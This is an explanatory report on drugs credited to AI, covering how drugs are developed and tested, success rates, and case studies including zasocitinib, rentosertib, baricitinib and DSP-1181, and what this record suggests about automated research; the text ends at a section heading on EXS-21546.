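# AI-discovered drugs: what became of the claims, and what the record says about automated research

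## How is a new drug found and tested, and what does AI do in it?

An AI-discovered drug is a medicine developed with essential help from a computer model trained on data. The model may have identified the target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, on which the drug acts), designed or selected the drug molecule, or found a new use for an existing drug. Since about 2019 companies and university laboratories have announced many such drugs, along with targets and biological findings that they credit to AI. At least one of the new uses has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In May 2022 the agency approved baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for adults in hospital with COVID-19, a use that the company BenevolentAI had proposed in early 2020 with the help of its AI system. As of December 2026 the FDA has not fully approved any new molecule that AI discovered or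 designed. Its first decision on a new molecule that some specialists describe that way, zasocitinib, is due in March 2027, but other specialists dispute the description.

Most drug development programmes fail, with or without AI, and they take a long time to fail. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) estimates that a drug entering human trials has a 6.7% chance of approval. The estimate is based on 10,954 programmes, each testing one drug against one disease, that the data company Citeline tracked between 2014 and 2023. Worldwide, 79 new active substances reached the market in 2025, according to *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials for drug makers.

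### From a target to a candidate

A project normally begins with a disease and a theory about what drives it. Researchers look for a target, a molecule in the body that genetic or biochemical evidence ties to the disease. Then they try to validate it by showing that a change in its activity changes the course of the disease. At this point they can show this only in cells, animals and human genetic data. They do not learn whether the theory holds in patients until patients take a drug that acts on the target, often most of a decade later. Even at this early stage, researchers can use AI to search genetic databases, measurements of diseased tissue and published papers, and to rank the proteins that look like promising targets.

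Once researchers have a target, chemists look for a hit, a molecule that binds to it. Traditionally, they test a large library of compounds, and hits are rare. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* cites a screen against one opioid receptor in which 51 of 284,220 compounds proved active, about one in 5,600. Even a library of that size contains only a tiny fraction of the molecules chemists could in principle make. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴. Much of the AI work in the field has gone into this step. Some models predict how a molecule will fit into a pocket of the protein and how tightly it will bind, so a computer can screen far more compounds than a laboratory could. Generative models propose molecules that nobody has made yet.

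A hit is usually a poor medicine at first, so chemists improve it in rounds. In each round they design a variant, make it, test it and use the result to design the next. Besides tighter binding, they want selectivity (the molecule should not affect other proteins) and solubility, as *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* explains. They also consider how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the compound, and whether it is toxic. Models that predict these properties reduce the number of variants chemists have to make and test. The rounds end when the team gives up or has a candidate, a molecule good enough to prepare for trials in people. About half of all discovery programmes never produce a candidate, according to *DrugGym*, a paper on a simulated testbed for drug discovery.

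Accuracy figures for any of these models can be too high, because developers usually score a model on past data, and the test cases may overlap with the training data. This overlap is called data leakage. A prospective test avoids it by having the model predict results that nobody has measured yet or that the testers keep hidden. A claim gets further support from independent replication, when people with no stake in it repeat the work and get the same result.

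### From animals to the regulator

Before testing a candidate in people, its developer tests it in cell cultures and animals for toxicity and for signs that it works. The developer then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials, which come in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose, and Phase II is the first real test of efficacy. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* gives typical sizes of 20 to 80 volunteers for Phase I and 100 to 300 participants for Phase II. Developers often split Phase II in two, and *Trained Immunity*, a roadmap for drug development, places the first demonstration of an effect in patients in Phase IIa and the choice of dose in Phase IIb. Phase III is the large confirmatory test, often against the treatment that patients already get. Each efficacy trial is judged by its primary endpoint, a measurement such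 as lung capacity after a year, which the company fixes in advance. At the end the regulator reviews all the data.

AI has a smaller part in this half of the work. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, expects it to help find patients, choose trial sites, draft regulatory documents and manage data. He adds that doctors still have to treat patients and follow them until the outcome is known, and that how long this takes depends on the disease.

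*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete single set of figures for durations and costs. It draws on FDA records and thousands of trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. The table below shows its estimates in 2018 dollars, with Chancellor's newer success rates in the last column and a discovery row from *DrugGym*.

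| Stage | Duration | Direct cost per drug | Share that moves on, data to 2018 | Share that moves on, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, up to a candidate | over 4.5 years | $13.5 million | about half | – |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2.6 years | $11.8 million | 68.0% | – |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | $7.1 million | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 2.8 years | $21.0 million | 35.9% | 28.0% |
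| Phase III | 3.2 years | $89.3 million | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 1.4 years | $2.6 million | 88.3% | 91.8% |

The phases overlap, so the total time is not the sum of their durations. The same data give about seven years from the first human trial to approval when measured from the start of one stage to the start of the next. Recent programmes have taken longer, with a median of 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), and 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Slower patient recruitment explains part of the rise.

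The cost of developing a drug depends heavily on what is included. Sertkaya and colleagues put the direct cost of one successful drug at $172.7 million, including studies after approval. Adding the money spent on failures brings it to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of tying up capital for years brings it to $879.3 million. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the cost at $2.67 billion for 2025, based on the total research spending of 20 large companies.

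Santoro (2026), in an opinion article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that AI has so far cut costs only in the early, cheap part of this process. That part costs more than the table suggests, though. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that work before human trials accounts for 6.8% of direct costs, but 40.2% of total costs once failures and the cost of capital are included, because a company pays for this work on every candidate, years before any sale. That larger cost would fall if fewer candidates failed later, so the estimates weaken Santoro's argument but don't refute it.

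The percentages in the table are base rates, the shares of comparable projects that succeed, and they serve as the starting estimate for a new project. Choosing the right base rate is hard because sources count successes differently. In Chancellor's data, a drug tested for four diseases and approved for one counts as one success and three failures. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number that won a first approval, and got 14.3% for 18 large companies. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2026) gives 13%. A group of AI drugs with a 12% success rate would therefore look much better than average against Chancellor's figure and slightly worse than average against the other two.

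### What Phase I and Phase II each put to the test

According to Santoro, drugs fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong. Phase I mostly tests the molecule. It measures whether the drug reaches the blood in the expected amount, how long it stays there, and whether it does harm at a dose that might be useful. The volunteers are often healthy, so the trial cannot show whether the target has anything to do with the disease, and a well-made molecule aimed at an irrelevant protein can pass. The theory about the disease isn't tested until Phase II, when patients take the drug. Drug Target Review, a trade publication, describes drugs that reached their target and had the expected biological effect but failed because the account of the disease was incomplete.

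Phase I trials no longer test only safety. Chancellor reports that their success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now enrol more patients at that stage and look for early hints of efficacy, which lets them drop weak ideas sooner. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary by Citeline's parent company, Norstella, still calls Phase I largely a safety hurdle. A failed Phase II trial does not prove that the target was wrong. Shaywitz, citing an evidence review by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, notes that too little of the drug may have reached the tissue, or the trial may have been poorly designed.

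Some programmes also stop for business reasons. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled six decades of published figures and attributed about 77% of clinical failures to biology (mainly efficacy and safety) and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, so their case against animal tests warrants more caution than their count of failures, which comes from other people's publications.

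Phase II is also where an improvement would help most. If every drug passed Phase I and Chancellor's other rates stayed as they are, about 14% of drugs entering trials would win approval. If every drug passed Phase II instead, about 24% would. These estimates are crude, because many of the extra drugs that passed one phase would fail the next. But Shaywitz and his co-authors, in a review led by Andreas Bender, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process and also found that improving clinical success around Phase II had the largest effect. They think the field lacks predictive validity, the degree to which a laboratory or computer test predicts what happens in patients. A very precise measurement helps little if its predictive validity is low, and a faster computer doesn't raise that validity.

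### A molecule that binds is not yet a drug

Chemists call a molecule that binds to a target a ligand. Shaywitz notes that public databases hold more than a million ligands with known biological activity, while marketed drugs number in the thousands. The gap exists because a medicine has to do more than bind to its target. It has to dissolve, survive the gut and the liver, reach the right tissue at a sufficient concentration, stay there long enough, leave the rest of the body mostly alone, and help the patient. A molecule that binds tightly to a brain protein in a test tube is useless against Alzheimer's disease if it cannot get from the blood into the brain. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), the review by Bender's group, compares the two tasks and shows that ligand discovery involves only some of the considerations in drug discovery.

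Many AI announcements concern ligands, which is unsurprising, since binding is quick to measure and the data are plentiful. Koller divides the whole task into getting from a disease to a mechanism, from the mechanism to a drug, and from the drug to the right patient. She thinks most of AI's visible progress is in the second step. A new ligand leaves the chance of success in patients about the same, but it can still be a real advance. For a protein that nobody had managed to bind before, it makes all the later work possible.

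### Four senses of "AI-discovered"

People call a drug "AI-discovered" when AI has contributed in any of four ways. Developers may use AI to choose the target, to design or select the molecule, to find a new use for an existing drug (repurposing), or to choose which disease or group of patients a drug in development should go to. IQVIA checked how AI was involved in a set of drug programmes for its 2026 report, and Roland (2026) gives the breakdown in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The largest share used AI to find a molecule, typically against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, a handful did both, and a smaller portion used it to choose the disease or the patients.

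A hypothetical drug shows how much the choice matters. Suppose university geneticists, working without AI, link an enzyme to kidney scarring in 2012. In 2021 a start-up uses a generative model to design K-7, a new molecule that blocks the enzyme. Before Phase II, a second model analyses blood samples and picks out the patients most likely to respond.

| Sense of "AI-discovered" | Does K-7 count? | What a good Phase II result would tell us about AI |
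|---|---|---|
| AI chose the target | No, geneticists did | Nothing: the credit for the theory is theirs |
| AI designed the molecule | Yes | It can produce a molecule fit for patients |
| AI found a new use | No, kidney scarring is its first use | Nothing |
| AI chose the disease or patients | Yes, it chose the patients | It may have spotted who responds, if other patients do worse |

If another laboratory's model later proposed K-7 for liver scarring, the drug would count as a new use in the liver but still not in the kidney. Other questions are a matter of degree, and no table can settle them. If chemists had drawn K-7 by hand and used software to rank the last thirty variants, some people would call it AI-discovered and others would reject the label. Andrew Radin, co-founder of Aria Pharmaceuticals, told Drug Discovery News' *Seeking intelligence* that the phrase AI "almost has become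 meaningless". His example was logistic regression, a statistical method built into Microsoft Excel. It is an AI technique, and somebody has surely used it while developing a drug without claiming that AI discovered anything.

This vagueness helps companies that are raising money. Santoro mentions Xaira, which launched in 2024 with $1 billion, and Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, which raised $600 million in 2025. A firm that has designed one molecule against a familiar target can present itself as having automated discovery. That impression benefits its existing shareholders, vendors of drug-design software, and large drug makers that want to show some return on an AI partnership. Sceptics can exploit the same vagueness by counting a drug as AI-discovered when it fails and crediting the human biologists when it works.

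A loose label also distorts statistics. Drugs do better when there is strong evidence that their target drives the disease, so a cohort that includes many molecules against well-proven targets will succeed more often for reasons that have little to do with AI. To avoid this, IQVIA included only programmes with verified AI involvement, which Roland concedes left a relatively small sample.

### Why forecasters of AI study this record

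Some forecasters expect research and development to become automated, with AI doing most of the research work that people now do. Early versions, called AI research agents, are built on language models and can propose hypotheses, plan experiments or analyse data with little human direction. Drug development is an unusually good place to check such expectations. It is a large and expensive field in which companies have used AI for years and publicly announced the results. Public registries list the trials that follow and record the endpoint before anyone knows the outcome. A company can describe a failed trial favourably or look for a subgroup of patients who did better, but it cannot credibly deny that the drug missed the endpoint the company had chosen.

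The same forecasters also debate an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The drug record is less direct evidence about this. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while a drug developer may wait years to learn whether a patient benefits, and Shaywitz and Koller both attribute AI's uneven progress largely to this difference in feedback. How much the record should change a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. If slow trials and frequent Phase II failures up to 2026 are about equally likely whether or not AI will soon automate its own development, the ratio is close to one. A long list of failed drugs should then hardly change forecasts of an intelligence explosion, though it could still change forecasts of how soon AI will produce new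 medicines.

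## How far have the most advanced AI-discovered drugs got?

Only a handful of drugs that could be called AI-discovered have reached Phase III, although venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). Two drugs get most of the attention. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has excellent results in large trials, but the company that discovered it is reluctant to call it an AI drug. Rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease, has a much better claim to be one, since AI picked both the target and the molecule, but the evidence that it helps patients comes from a trial of 71 people.

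### How Nimbus and Schrödinger found zasocitinib

Zasocitinib came out of Nimbus Therapeutics, which the investment firm Atlas Venture and the chemistry software company Schrödinger founded in 2009, as BioPharma Dive reports. Members of the original team write in *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's magazine Extrapolations, that they wanted targets with genetic or clinical evidence, a known protein structure, a good fit with Schrödinger's software, and patients who needed a better treatment. In 2011 the enzyme tyrosine kinase 2 (TYK2) met all of these conditions. TYK2 relays signals from several of the immune system's messengers, including interleukin-23 (IL-23), which drives the inflammation in psoriasis. Finding the target did not require AI because geneticists had already tied TYK2 to immune diseases.

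The chemistry was the hard part because TYK2 has three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, and the pocket where the enzymes catalyse their reactions is nearly identical in all four. A drug that fills the pocket in TYK2 tends to block the others too, causing side effects. The team still targeted this pocket and developed a candidate that largely spared JAK2 and moderately spared the other two. Around then, Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a molecule could switch off TYK2 very selectively from a second site on the enzyme. Nimbus dropped its candidate and started again at that site, so what may be the most important idea in the project came from a rival's laboratory work.

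Schrödinger's main tool was free energy perturbation (FEP), a way of calculating how a small change to a molecule alters the strength of its binding. Suppose chemists have measured compound A and are considering a variant, B. The computer simulates the movement of the atoms from the physical forces between them, and gradually turns A into B. It does this once with the molecule inside the protein and once with the molecule in water. No chemist could carry out such a transformation, but that doesn't matter, because the change in free energy depends only on the start and the end. The difference between the two runs gives the change in binding:

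ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B, in the protein) − ΔG(A→B, in water)

A negative result means B binds more tightly. At room temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold change in binding strength, so the calculation must be quite accurate to be useful. Repeating the calculation with a related protein gives an estimate of selectivity.

The team assessed more than 13,000 compounds with FEP. Schrödinger estimates that testing them in the laboratory would have taken over five years. At the new site, the team found the cores of very tightly binding molecules in about three months. The final compound, tested against 631 enzymes of the same broad class, inhibited only one by more than half. Schrödinger sells the software, so its estimate of the time saved deserves some caution, but the selectivity was measured in the laboratory. The whole search took much longer than those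 three months, since Nimbus picked the target in 2011 and identified the compound in 2020.

### Is zasocitinib an AI drug?

Schrödinger's article credits physics-based simulation and does not mention machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic* (2026) attributes the same 13,000 compounds to physics-based simulation combined with machine learning. Both descriptions could be accurate if machine learning played a supporting role, such as predicting solubility or choosing which compounds to simulate. The difference matters because a machine-learning model predicts from past measurements, while FEP calculates its predictions from a physical model of the molecules. Many chemists would call FEP computational chemistry, a field much older than the current enthusiasm for AI.

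The people involved disagree about the label. In 2022 Nimbus Therapeutics called its method structure-based drug design, in which chemists work from detailed images of the protein with a molecule bound to it. In September 2026 the trade publication PharmaVoice asked Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research and development, about the phrase "first AI-approved drug". He said it was "not the term I would use", since the compound dates from 2020, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. Graham Heap, who leads the zasocitinib programme at Takeda, the drug's current owner, was less reserved, telling Dermatology Times that AI greatly increases the number of compounds researchers can design and screen.

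Tummino's remark is somewhat credible because Nimbus could easily profit from the more fashionable description. But the remark also suits Nimbus, which presents itself as a company of skilled drug hunters who use other people's tools. Its chief executive, Kazimi (2026), writes in *Evolving Drug Discovery* that its strategy has never been to build novel technologies itself, and wonders whether AI is only "a more compelling description" of methods that computational chemists have long relied on.

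On the broadest reading, AI helped to design the zasocitinib molecule, but it did not choose the drug's target. Any machine learning that went into the drug dates from 2020 or earlier, so zasocitinib is poor evidence about generative models or the language models that AI research agents run on.

### Zasocitinib in patients

Nimbus began a Phase IIb trial in August 2021 and announced the first results in November 2022, according to LifeSciVC, a blog by one of its investors. BioSpace's *Takeda Bets $4B Upfront on Nimbus’ TYK2 Inhibitor* reports that the trial had 259 patients. The highest dose completely cleared the skin of a third of the patients who took it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's $4B drug clears psoriasis in one-third of patients*. Takeda paid $4 billion for the drug and promised up to $2 billion more if annual sales pass certain levels.

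By then there was little doubt that a drug could treat the disease by blocking TYK2, as zasocitinib does. In September 2022 the FDA had approved Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), the first medicine to work this way, for the same disease. It was still uncertain whether Nimbus had made a good molecule, and perhaps a better one than Sotyktu.

Two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants in 21 countries, compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. Doctors rated how clear the skin looked and also used the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI), which combines the area affected with the redness, thickness and scaling of the patches. PASI 90 means an improvement of at least 90%, and PASI 100 means no psoriasis is left. The table gives the results Takeda (2026) announced, with the smaller trial first where there are two figures.

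| Result by week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% and 69.2% | 32.1% and 29.7% | 10.7% and 12.6% |
| PASI 90 | 61.3% and 51.9% | 16.8% and 15.9% | 5.0% and 4.0% |
| PASI 100 | 33.4% and 25.2% | 2.9% and 4.3% | 0.7% and 1.1% |
| Any adverse event | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event | 3.0% | 1.5% | under 1% |

These are large effects, and chance can't plausibly explain them. In both trials, the drug beat placebo on both primary endpoints, which were clear or almost clear skin and a 75% improvement in PASI. In the larger trial, over 90% of the patients who were responding at week 40 and stayed on the drug were still responding at week 60. The rate of complete clearance was similar to the Phase IIb rate in one trial but fell to a quarter of patients in the other.

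The safety results were less favorable. Serious adverse events were about twice as frequent with zasocitinib as with apremilast, although the most common complaints were colds and acne, and Takeda reports no new safety signals. The FDA will presumably look at the serious events closely. It requires warnings about serious risks on older drugs that block the JAK enzymes, but BioPharma Dive notes that Sotyktu does not carry those warnings.

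Takeda then tested its drug directly against Sotyktu. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reported on 11 June 2026 that Takeda's drug had won, though the company had released few details. The full figures followed at a congress in Vienna in September. At week 16, zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, against 13.9% for Sotyktu, according to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. That is about one more patient with clear skin for every four or five treated. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, says that no earlier trial had directly compared two drugs with this mechanism, or used complete clearance as its primary endpoint.

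This trial is the most informative of the set about what computation contributed. The two drugs act on the same enzyme in the same disease, so the difference between them has to come from the molecules and their doses. Stein Gold offers two explanations. Zasocitinib is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for related enzymes, compared with about 87 times for Sotyktu, and it blocks IL-23 for 24 hours, compared with just under five for Sotyktu. Nimbus had long argued that greater selectivity would allow higher doses. The FEP calculations helped the chemists improve selectivity, so computation plausibly contributed to the drug's effect on patients' skin.

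The trial shows that a team guided by computation made a better molecule than a strong competitor had, but not how much of the improvement came from the computation. Nobody repeated the project without the software. Nimbus also came to the target after Bristol Myers Squibb and could learn from its choice of binding site. Later drugs in a class often improve on the first one, and they did so before AI.

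The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review, which it aims to finish four months sooner than a standard one. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the expected decision in mid-March 2027. The European regulator is also reviewing the drug. Approval is likely, because about 92% of the applications in Chancellor's data were approved and few of them can have had stronger trials. Forecasters would learn very little from an approval that they hadn't already learned from the Phase III results.

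### How AI found rentosertib

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Doctors track its progress by measuring forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but don't stop it. In the trials that led to nintedanib's approval, patients on placebo lost more than 200 millilitres (mL) in a year.

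Insilico Medicine used one AI system to help choose rentosertib's target and another to help design the molecule. Ren and colleagues (2024), a team led by the company, describe the process in *Nature Biotechnology*. The first system, PandaOmics, compared gene activity in scarred and healthy tissue, combined this with information mined from papers, patents, grants and trial records, and ranked proteins by their promise as targets. The researchers chose a signalling enzyme called TNIK. The second system, a collection of generative models called Chemistry42, proposed new molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists selected some of these, tested them and fed the results into further rounds of design. Insilico says it went from target discovery to a drug candidate in about 18 months, although a company that times its own project can choose when to start counting. *DrugGym* gives over four and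 a half years as typical for the discovery stage.

One of the trial's lead investigators says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Cancer researchers had studied the protein for years and had made molecules that block it, because it takes part in a signalling pathway that drives some bowel tumours. The new idea was that blocking it would help scarred lungs. That is a much bolder contribution than anything software did for zasocitinib, because researchers had already linked zasocitinib's target to the disease in the literature. Rentosertib is also a riskier drug, because no earlier medicine had tested the theory behind it in patients.

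### What the trial of 71 patients found

Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the Phase IIa trial in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients at 21 sites in China to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

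The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one adverse event. That share was 72.2% at the lowest dose, 83.3% at both higher doses and 70.6% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Lung capacity, the result that made headlines, was a secondary endpoint. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6) in those on placebo.

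A rise is striking in a disease that usually causes steady loss, but the intervals are very wide. The key figure is the difference between the groups, which is 118.7 mL. The published intervals give a rough estimate of its uncertainty. Each extends about two standard errors either side of the average, so the standard errors are about 45 mL for the drug and 49 mL for the placebo. The standard error of the difference is then √(45² + 49²), or about 66 mL, which gives a 95% interval of about −11 to 249 mL. The trial is therefore compatible with a benefit larger than any existing drug provides, but also just compatible with no benefit. This calculation does not account for the fact that the trial compared three doses with placebo, and the best of three will tend to look good partly by luck.

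In groups this small, one patient can noticeably change the average. If one person's reading changes by 400 mL, perhaps because of a chest infection at the first visit, the average of 18 people moves by 22 mL, which is more than the average loss on placebo. Patients who drop out can also distort the result, especially if they leave because they are getting worse. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether an early gain lasts in a disease that develops over years.

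Maher and colleagues tested ziritaxestat, another drug for the same disease, against a placebo in 23 patients, also for 12 weeks, and published the results in 2018. Lung capacity rose by 8 mL on the drug and fell by 87 mL on placebo, a difference nearly as large as rentosertib's. Two Phase III trials with about 1,300 patients then found no benefit, and the sponsors stopped them early in 2021. One precedent doesn't show that rentosertib will fail, but it is a good reason not to treat 98.4 mL as an established effect.

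The small trial was still useful because it showed that patients can take the drug for three months without frequent severe harm, and it gave Insilico a dose to test in later trials. Even the safety evidence is limited, since a side effect that appeared in none of the 18 patients on the top dose could still have a true rate as high as 15%. The trial supports the view that software can produce a usable molecule against a target that software also chose, but it is still unclear whether that target was the right one.

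### The Phase III trial of rentosertib

Insilico's Phase III trial should come much closer to an answer. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the design, the investigators plan to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare rentosertib with a placebo over a full year. If half of the patients take the drug and results vary between patients about as much as they did in Phase IIa, the uncertainty around the difference would shrink from roughly ±130 mL to about ±45 mL. Results will probably vary more over a whole year, but a trial of this size would still be very likely to detect a true benefit of 118 mL.

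The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. That presumably means approval in China, because the FDA has been unwilling to accept trials from China alone as sufficient evidence for some other drugs. This trial is the best single test now under way of whether an AI system can pick a new target that works in patients, and its results are about three years away.

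### Baricitinib, intismeran and other borderline cases

Baricitinib, an old arthritis pill, has the best evidence of saving lives of any AI-assisted medicine. In February 2020 BenevolentAI's researchers searched a knowledge graph, a large database of links between drugs, genes and diseases, for approved medicines that might help against the new coronavirus. They proposed baricitinib because it calms inflammation and blocks a protein that helps viruses enter cells. The British RECOVERY trial later tested it in 8,156 hospital patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those who received it had died, compared with 14% of those who received usual care alone. The American company Incyte had discovered the molecule years earlier and licensed it to Eli Lilly, which developed it for arthritis, so the AI's contribution was the new use.

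It is debatable how much credit the AI deserves even for that. Other drugs that dampen the immune system, such as dexamethasone, also reduce deaths from severe COVID-19, so baricitinib probably works mainly by calming inflammation, and its effect on viral entry may contribute little. Doctors were trying many anti-inflammatory drugs in 2020 and might have tried this one anyway. Still, BenevolentAI publicly named it within weeks of the outbreak and before any trial, which few AI predictions about medicines can match.

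Intismeran autogene, a cancer therapy from Merck and Moderna, does not fit the usual categories well. Moderna makes it separately for each patient. A laboratory sequences the tumour, and an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations that seem most likely to provoke an immune attack. Moderna then makes messenger RNA that prompts the immune system to recognise them. In a Phase IIb trial of 157 patients who had had melanoma removed, those given intismeran with the established drug Keytruda had a 44% lower risk of relapse or death than those given Keytruda alone, though the margin of error just included no effect. In 2026 the companies announced that the Phase III trial in melanoma had met its endpoints, survival without recurrence and survival without distant spread.

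Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they describe it as making decisions for individual patients rather than developing a drug. That distinction is hard to maintain here, because the algorithm's choices determine what the medicine contains. A stronger reservation is that the trials compared intismeran plus Keytruda with Keytruda alone. No group received a version based on mutations that people had picked by simpler rules, so the result supports the treatment as a whole but doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

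As with zasocitinib, the developers of two other drugs in Phase III used computation to make a better molecule against a proven target. Generate Biomedicines reports that it used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, so that it binds more tightly and lasts longer in the body. Patients would need an injection only every six months. The antibody targets TSLP, an immune messenger that the approved asthma drug tezepelumab already blocks. Generate's two trials began in January 2026 and should enrol 786 people each, with results in late 2028 or early 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Relay Therapeutics started a Phase III trial of its breast cancer drug RLY-2608 in 2025. Its chemists relied on long simulations of how the target protein moves, and there are the same doubts as with zasocitinib about whether to call the drug AI-discovered.

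The table shows the status of the six drugs in early December 2026. Rentosertib is the only one for which AI proposed a target with no earlier clinical support in the disease, and its Phase III trial has barely begun.

| Drug and disease | What AI or computation did | Novelty of the target | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design the molecule, mainly by physics-based simulation | Known; Sotyktu already acts on it | Three positive Phase III trials, one of them against Sotyktu; FDA decision due March 2027 |
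| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | New for this disease; known in cancer research | Phase IIa, 71 patients, promising but imprecise; Phase III under way |
| Baricitinib, COVID-19 | Proposed a new use for an existing drug | Known; the drug was on sale for arthritis | Fewer deaths in a trial of 8,156 patients; full FDA approval in 2022 |
| Intismeran autogene, melanoma | Selects the tumour mutations for each patient | Different in every patient | Phase III met its endpoints, in combination with Keytruda |
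| GB-0895, severe asthma | Optimised the antibody | Known; tezepelumab already acts on it | Two Phase III trials under way |
| RLY-2608, breast cancer | Helped design the molecule, largely by simulation | Known; approved drugs already act on it | Phase III started in 2025 |

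## Why did other widely announced AI drugs fail?

While zasocitinib and rentosertib advanced, companies gave up on several other drugs that they or the press had presented as products of AI or advanced computation. They dropped six of the best known between January 2022 and August 2025. Three of these (BEN-2293, REC-994 and VRG50635) reached patients and did not noticeably help, so the theory of the disease behind each was probably wrong. The problem with DSP-1181, EXS-21546 and SGR-2921 seems to have been the molecule, which is more surprising because most of AI's visible progress is in making molecules. These verdicts are tentative because companies publish a good deal about a drug when it enters trials but very little once they lose interest in it.

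### DSP-1181, the "first AI-designed drug"

On 30 January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced that DSP-1181, a molecule created with AI, had entered a Phase I trial in Japan. Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, called the trial "a key milestone in drug discovery". DSP-1181 activates a serotonin receptor called 5-HT1A, and the companies planned to test it first in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Sumitomo contributed its knowledge of this family of receptors, and Exscientia used its design software, Centaur Chemist. The University of Dundee's copy of the announcement, *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020), reports that the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years.

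Some specialists were less enthusiastic from the start. BioCentury's *AI strengthens grip on low hanging fruit* (2020), published the next day, argued that AI was speeding up chemistry that drug makers already knew how to do and had not yet changed how often drugs fail. Derek Lowe, a chemist then at Novartis who writes a widely read blog, thought the software had probably saved a few months, according to *AI Tackles OCD*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

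CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues chemical substances, later reviewed the patents. Exscientia and Sumitomo had made and tested 350 compounds. One of the patents specifically claims three of them, all with the same basic shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 1967. CAS concluded that chemists would probably have found such molecules from the existing literature. The companies had not disclosed which compound was DSP-1181, and molecules of the same shape can behave quite differently in the body, but the analysis suggests that chemists could have found the drug without AI.

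Sumitomo dropped the drug two years after the announcement. Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma's *Q3 FY2021 Earnings Presentation & Call Transcript* (2022) gives the reason as "the failure to achieve the expected criterion in the Phase I study". The company did not name the criterion or give the size of the trial. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, writes that the drug had a favourable safety profile. If so, the volunteers may have had too little of it in their blood, it may have worn off too soon (the companies had wanted a long-acting drug), or it may have shown too little activity in the brain. Sumitomo's statement is consistent with any of these explanations, and also with a safety problem.

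### EXS-21546, Exscientia's cancer drug

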